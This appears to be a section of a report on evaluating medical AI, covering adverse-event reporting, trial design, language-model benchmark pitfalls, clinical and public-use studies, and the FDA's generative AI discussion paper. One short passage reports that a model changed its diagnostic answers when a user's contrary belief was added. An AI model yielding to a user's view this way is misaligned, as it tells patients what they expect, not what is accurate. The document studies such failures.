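### Injuries, recalls and missing reports

Regulators also rely on reports of problems after a product is on sale. Of the 266 US reports on machine-learning devices from 2015 to October 2021, 43 described harm to a patient, including two deaths. In one of the fatal cases, staff used their own settings on an ultrasound scanner instead of the manufacturer's, and the scan did not show a leaking heart valve. The other death was reported in an anonymous complaint about software that calculates insulin doses, and the manufacturer could not confirm the complaint.

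The more common injuries were easy to notice. Twenty-three patients had extra X-rays, usually because a scan failed, and moving machinery struck three others. Only one of the 266 reports concerned computer-assisted detection software, although radiologists had used such programs on millions of mammograms.

These programs probably contributed to more missed cancers than were reported. When a scanner hits a patient, everyone knows something has gone wrong. If a program fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, the cancer may not appear for a year, and the hospital will probably treat the miss as the radiologist's mistake. Manufacturers submitted 241 of the reports and hospitals only 11, so most came from companies that might never learn about a missed diagnosis.

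Recalls have a similar weakness, because someone has to notice a fault before a company can correct it or withdraw the product. A diagnostic model with few reports and no recalls may be safe, or its errors may be going unnoticed.

### How much evidence is enough?

Supporters of faster deployment can point out that current care is imperfect. In MASAI, standard screening with two radiologists had a sensitivity of 73.8%. If AI support finds 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, a one-year delay in a programme that screens 100,000 women a year means about 140 fewer cancers found at screening. Some of the women with those cancers will have worse outcomes because of the delay.

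Trials are also slow and expensive, and software changes quickly. MASAI enrolled its first patients in 2021 and published its main result in 2026. By then, the developer had replaced the version used in the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but did no better on interval cancers. Requiring a new five-year trial for every update would leave hospitals using old software.

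Human error justifies using a model only if the model reduces the total harm. AI and human errors differ in kind, so similar error rates do not necessarily mean similar harm. A radiologist who misses cancers when tired affects their own patients, and a second reader may well catch the mistake. A model with a failure mode repeats it at every hospital that uses the same version, and the second reader may not be good at catching it. But a doctor and a model that miss different cancers can find more together than either does alone.

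Much of the disagreement depends on whether a hospital would notice a harmful tool in ordinary use. Suppose a new tool has an 80% chance of preventing 100 deaths a year and a 20% chance of causing 300. Using it would prevent a net 20 deaths a year on average. Suppose also that a one-year trial would reliably show whether the tool prevents deaths or causes them.

| Policy | Average deaths prevented over five years |
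|---|---|
| Use it everywhere now, and never notice any harm | 100 |
| Run a trial for a year, then use it only if it helps | 320 |
| Introduce it now at a random half of hospitals, then decide after a year | 330 |
| Use it everywhere now, and reliably notice any harm after a year | 340 |

Waiting for a trial leads to avoidable deaths if monitoring works as well as the trial would, but skipping the trial leads to far more deaths if it doesn't. The numbers are invented, but real hospitals have little reason to assume that their situation matches the last row. Early computer-aided mammography and the Epic sepsis model both spread widely before independent studies revealed their weaknesses. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds little direct evidence on how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

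When a tool looks promising but a health service cannot install it everywhere at once, choosing the first hospitals at random is an attractive compromise. It helps some patients immediately and allows a fair comparison with the hospitals still waiting. For a minor update to a tool that has already passed a trial, it may be enough to run a silent trial of the new version and repeat the earlier stress tests.

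The amount of evidence should also depend on what the tool does. The Manchester program only changes the order in which radiologists read X-rays, so its main danger is that a patient waits longer. A silent trial followed by a supervised roll-out is a reasonable standard for it. The blood-culture tool can lead doctors to skip a test that would have found an infection, and the infection may then go undiscovered. That tool needs a randomised trial before routine use, as does any system that would clear a scan without a doctor looking at it.

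## Exam scores and diagnostic systems built on language models

An X-ray classifier takes one kind of image and returns a score for a known disease. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Many of these models can also read images, so a single system can take a patient's story, blood results and scans and write a diagnosis. Developers often cite scores on medical exam questions as evidence for such systems, but these questions resemble clinical work even less than a held-out set of X-rays does.

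### Free text in, free text out

People can describe the same chest pain in thousands of ways, so no test set covers all the inputs a language model will receive. The model's answers also don't come from a fixed set of labels, which makes them harder to score. Suppose a patient has a blood clot in the lung, and the model lists a pulled muscle, pneumonia and a clot as possible causes and suggests seeing a doctor within a week. The list includes the correct disease, but the advice could be fatal. A tester could count this answer as a success or a failure, so a sensitivity figure means little unless the testers define what counts as a correct answer.

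The output can also vary between runs, because most language models choose each word partly at random, and a single run through an exam cannot show which errors would recur. For example, two hypothetical models could both have an accuracy of 90%, where one gives a wrong answer on 10% of its attempts at any question and the other is always wrong on the same 10% of questions. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would cut the first model's error rate to at most 2.8% but leave the second's at 10%.

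### What exam questions leave out

Most medical benchmarks, or standard question sets, are multiple choice, but real patients don't come with a list of diagnoses that is certain to include the right one. *Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the options help GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on 949 diagnostic questions from MedQA, which resembles a licensing exam, and 921 from the harder MedXpertQA. Hiding the options lowered accuracy by 22.2% on MedQA, to 59.9%, and by 3.9% on MedXpertQA, to 19.3%.

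Small changes in wording also shifted the model's answers. Adding a user's belief that contradicted the model's original answer had a larger effect than adding a sentence expressing anxiety or rewriting the case in the first person. Exam questions have none of these features, and they usually contain every fact needed for the answer.

The questions may also have been in the training data, a problem called benchmark contamination. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet, where many exam questions appear with their answers. If a model has memorised a share c of the questions and would get a share a of unfamiliar ones right, its expected score is:

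score = c + (1 − c) × a

A model that would get 70% of new questions right scores 76% if it has memorised a fifth of the exam, and 85% if it has memorised half. Such memorisation resembles having the same patient in the training and test sets, except that outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data. Searching for exact copies of exam questions also misses paraphrases.

One check is to compare the score with results on newly written questions of the same difficulty. This takes many questions, because with 200 the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, as large as the inflation in the first example. Private hospital records are a better defence, provided the developer has never had access to them. The problem can arise easily. For example, the patient questions in Li and colleagues' main benchmark come from a collection that other researchers had used to train medical language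 models. Li and colleagues did not use the doctors' original replies as the answer key, so memorising those replies would help a model less.

### Dangerous errors among 34 models

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counted dangerous errors separately from harmless ones. It tested 34 models that anyone can download, including Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1. It tested no closed commercial models, so the scores do not show what the strongest systems can do.

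Each model answered 200 text-only, multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. A radiologist had marked every option that could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if a doctor acted on it. A wrong answer that was one of these options counted as a high-risk error. The error also counted as "dangerous overconfidence" if the model kept giving the same answer when asked repeatedly, which for a four-option question asked 20 times meant at least 19 identical answers.

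| What the model received with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| A short explanation by a radiologist who knew the answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Passages from a simple search of a radiology website | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step AI search of the same site | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
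| As much retrieved text as the model could take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

Accuracy and safety diverged most clearly in the comparison of the two kinds of search. With the multi-step search, the average model got about four more of the 200 questions right than with the other search, but it also made nearly five more confident, dangerous errors. A hospital that compared only accuracy would have chosen the multi-step search.

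The study's title overstates its results, however. In all six conditions, between 40% and 47% of wrong answers were high-risk, so a large gain in accuracy generally meant fewer high-risk errors. Accuracy was a poor guide to the number of high-risk errors mainly when the difference between two systems was small, and the researchers did not test those small differences for statistical significance. When a second radiologist labelled the options, the two radiologists agreed on only 60% of the high-risk labels.

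More worryingly, the models' confidence was also high when they made high-risk errors. Without added evidence, their average consistency score was 87.8% on these errors and 94.9% on correct answers, so they were more like the invented model that always fails on the same questions. In a separate test of eight models, taking a majority vote over repeated answers changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with a single answer generated without randomness.

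Different models also failed on the same questions. On fifteen questions, more than half of the 34 models made a high-risk error, and on two of those, all 34 were wrong. When Wind and colleagues combined models in groups of three, all three chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions. If three models each failed independently on 20% of questions, all three would be wrong on only 0.8%. A second language model may therefore be a weak check on the first.

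*MedFailBench* (Ozkan, 2026) also labels failures by severity, from 1 for awkward wording to 5 for advice such as false reassurance in an emergency. It has 44 invented cases, and the most common type of failure is not sending a patient for urgent care. Only one doctor has reviewed the cases, and the paper does not rank any models, so for now the benchmark is more useful as a list of possible failures than as a measure of safety.

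### Ten models and the doctors on the ward

Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, gave ten commercial models the notes, test results, scans and radiology reports of patients treated at a large public hospital in Johannesburg in 2025. Pairs of senior specialists agreed on a reference diagnosis for 300 cases. The records were private and recent, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

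Three language models then scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the specialists' answer. They did the same for the diagnoses that the hospital's own doctors had recorded on the ward. A safety score of 1 or 2 meant that treating the patient based on that diagnosis would probably cause major or critical harm.

| Source of the diagnosis | Low safety scores |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% |
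| Gemini 3 Pro (Preview), Claude 4.5 Sonnet, o3 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 16% |
| o4-mini, Claude 4.1 Opus | 18% |
| Ward doctors, 139 cases chosen mostly at random | 20% |
| Ward doctors, 161 cases on which they and the models disagreed | 23% |

All ten models also had significantly better average scores than the ward doctors. The models are from 2025, and newer versions may do better.

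The comparison somewhat favours the models. Ward doctors examined the patients, decided which tests to order and wrote the notes that the models later read. They also worked under time pressure and often did not write down a list of alternative diagnoses, which lowered their overall score. The gap was smaller on diagnostic accuracy alone, where the doctors averaged 2.72 out of 5 and the models 2.91 to 3.36. The study is good evidence that a language model could give these doctors a useful second opinion, but not that it could do their job.

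The figure of 10–18% is also uncertain. The AI jury was about one point stricter than human specialists. After the researchers adjusted for this and used a more demanding definition of severe risk, the rate was below 3% for every model and for the ward. The article is inconsistent about whether the researchers counted low safety scores or low overall scores. Some of the "unsafe" answers may have been right. When the most senior specialists reviewed 20 cases on which the models and the original specialists strongly disagreed, nine of the ten models scored higher than the original specialists. However, the senior reviewers could see the models' diagnoses, which may have influenced them.

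The average scores hid two practical problems. The Claude models gave a diagnosis in only about 65% of cases, mainly because they accepted no more than 100 images, and the scores excluded the unanswered cases. While studying the disputed cases, the researchers also discovered that they had sent every radiology report as an unreadable 128-by-128-pixel image, yet the models had still produced diagnoses. With readable reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score rose from 2.90 to 3.28. A hospital could make the same mistake without noticing, because a fluent diagnosis gives no sign that the model could not read a document.

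### When members of the public use the model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people without medical training. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from self-care to an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home. They also gave the full descriptions directly to the models.

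| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the comparison group on either question. The comparison group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The conversations suggest that this happened because people often left out important symptoms and because the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and users could not tell which were which. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures either.

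The three models date from 2024, and a newer one that asks better follow-up questions could narrow the gap. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or less clearly. But the study is strong evidence against inferring a chatbot's value to patients from its score on complete case descriptions. The models themselves also named the condition far more reliably than they judged its urgency, even though urgency matters more to a patient deciding whether to stay at home.

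### The FDA's discussion paper

In August 2026, the US regulator, the FDA, published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper asking for views on how to evaluate these systems. Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves existing rules for diagnostic software unchanged. After its release, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

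*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) suggests judging risk by how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output could be and by how independently the software acts. It lists four levels of independence.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | Explains what a blood test measures |
| Directs action | Tells someone with chest pain to go to hospital |
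| Acts under a professional's supervision | Orders a scan once a doctor approves |
| Acts autonomously | Orders the scan without approval |

Lenz compares the axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO's risk standard, since errors are more likely to cause harm when nobody oversees the software. Oversight reduces this risk only if the overseer catches the errors, and automation bias makes this doubtful. The lowest level may also cause harm. A patient who reads that a headache is "usually a migraine" may stay at home even though the software gave no instruction.

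FDA officials based the proposed two-step evaluation on how doctors train and qualify. In the first step, benchmarking, the company tests the finished product's knowledge, reasoning and safety on standard tasks. The second step, clinical confirmation, could involve old patient records, actors playing patients, review by clinicians, a silent trial or a prospective study. The amount of evidence required would depend on the risk.

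The comparison with doctors is useful because nobody tests a doctor on every possible patient. But an exam predicts a doctor's ability partly because people who can answer hard questions can usually do easier things too, such as noticing that a report is unreadable. It isn't safe to assume the same of a language model, so testing has to rely mostly on the second step.

Officials also ask whether they could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would get useful tools to patients sooner, but it depends on monitoring that can detect missed diagnoses, which hospitals and manufacturers seldom report.

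### Responses from industry, clinicians and patients

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them. It warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It also wants clinicians' oversight and practical experience to be central to the design.

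Monitoring is likely to be a major point of dispute. Healthcare Dive reports that when the FDA asked earlier about how AI devices perform in use, patients wanted stronger reporting after products go on sale. Medical groups said manufacturers should be responsible for it, while device companies preferred existing rules to new requirements for every product. If companies succeed in limiting monitoring, the FDA will have less reason to accept weaker evidence before sale.

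Specialists in device regulation mostly complain that the paper lacks detail. Lenz says it does not explain how a company should write the requirements that its product must meet, although the pass marks for any test depend on them. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper does not set out how much evidence each level of risk would require or which software counts as a medical device. Formal policy could take months or years.

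### Which testing methods still work

FMEA needs little change, because a team can list failures without listing every possible input. The team would add new failures, such as an invented test result, a missing document or a patient who leaves out a symptom. Ozkan's categories are a reasonable starting point.

Language models make it easier to test with altered inputs, since anyone can change a patient's age or reorder the symptoms in a sentence. But testers have to separate the effect of the change from random variation. If a model is right on 90% of attempts at a case, one attempt at the original and one at an altered version will differ in correctness 18% of the time even if the alteration has no effect. Testers should therefore run each version many times. Repeated runs are not a substitute for testing on more patients, because a thousand correct answers about 50 patients may be little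 better evidence than one correct answer about each.

To compare error rates between groups of patients, testers need a narrow question with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the answer told the patient to get emergency care. They can then calculate sensitivity and specificity for each group. The groups should include people who write in a second language or describe symptoms vaguely, as well as those defined by age, sex or disease.

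Fixed thresholds are harder to adapt to language models, because a written diagnosis usually comes without a score. Consistency across repeated answers could substitute for a score, but in Wind and colleagues' study it barely separated correct answers from dangerous ones. The length of the list of diagnoses also acts as a kind of threshold, since a longer list includes more dangerous diseases and more false alarms. The wording of the input can change that length. When Li and colleagues rewrote patients' messages in neutral medical language, several models gave shorter, more plausible lists that left out more of the likely and dangerous conditions. A hospital therefore has to test the model together with its exact instructions and any software that rewrites the input.

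A hospital also has to know which model it is using. Many products will run on another company's model, which that company can update. Covington notes that the FDA is asking how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates. A contract that fixes the version would let the hospital repeat its tests before switching to a new one.

Silent trials work well for a system that reads hospital records and writes a diagnosis, and a silent trial could have exposed the unreadable reports in Johannesburg. A chatbot that questions patients can't be tested this way, because each reply affects what the patient writes next, so someone has to see it. Developers can start with actors or volunteers, as Bean and colleagues did, and then move to real patients, with a clinician reading each conversation before anyone acts on the advice.
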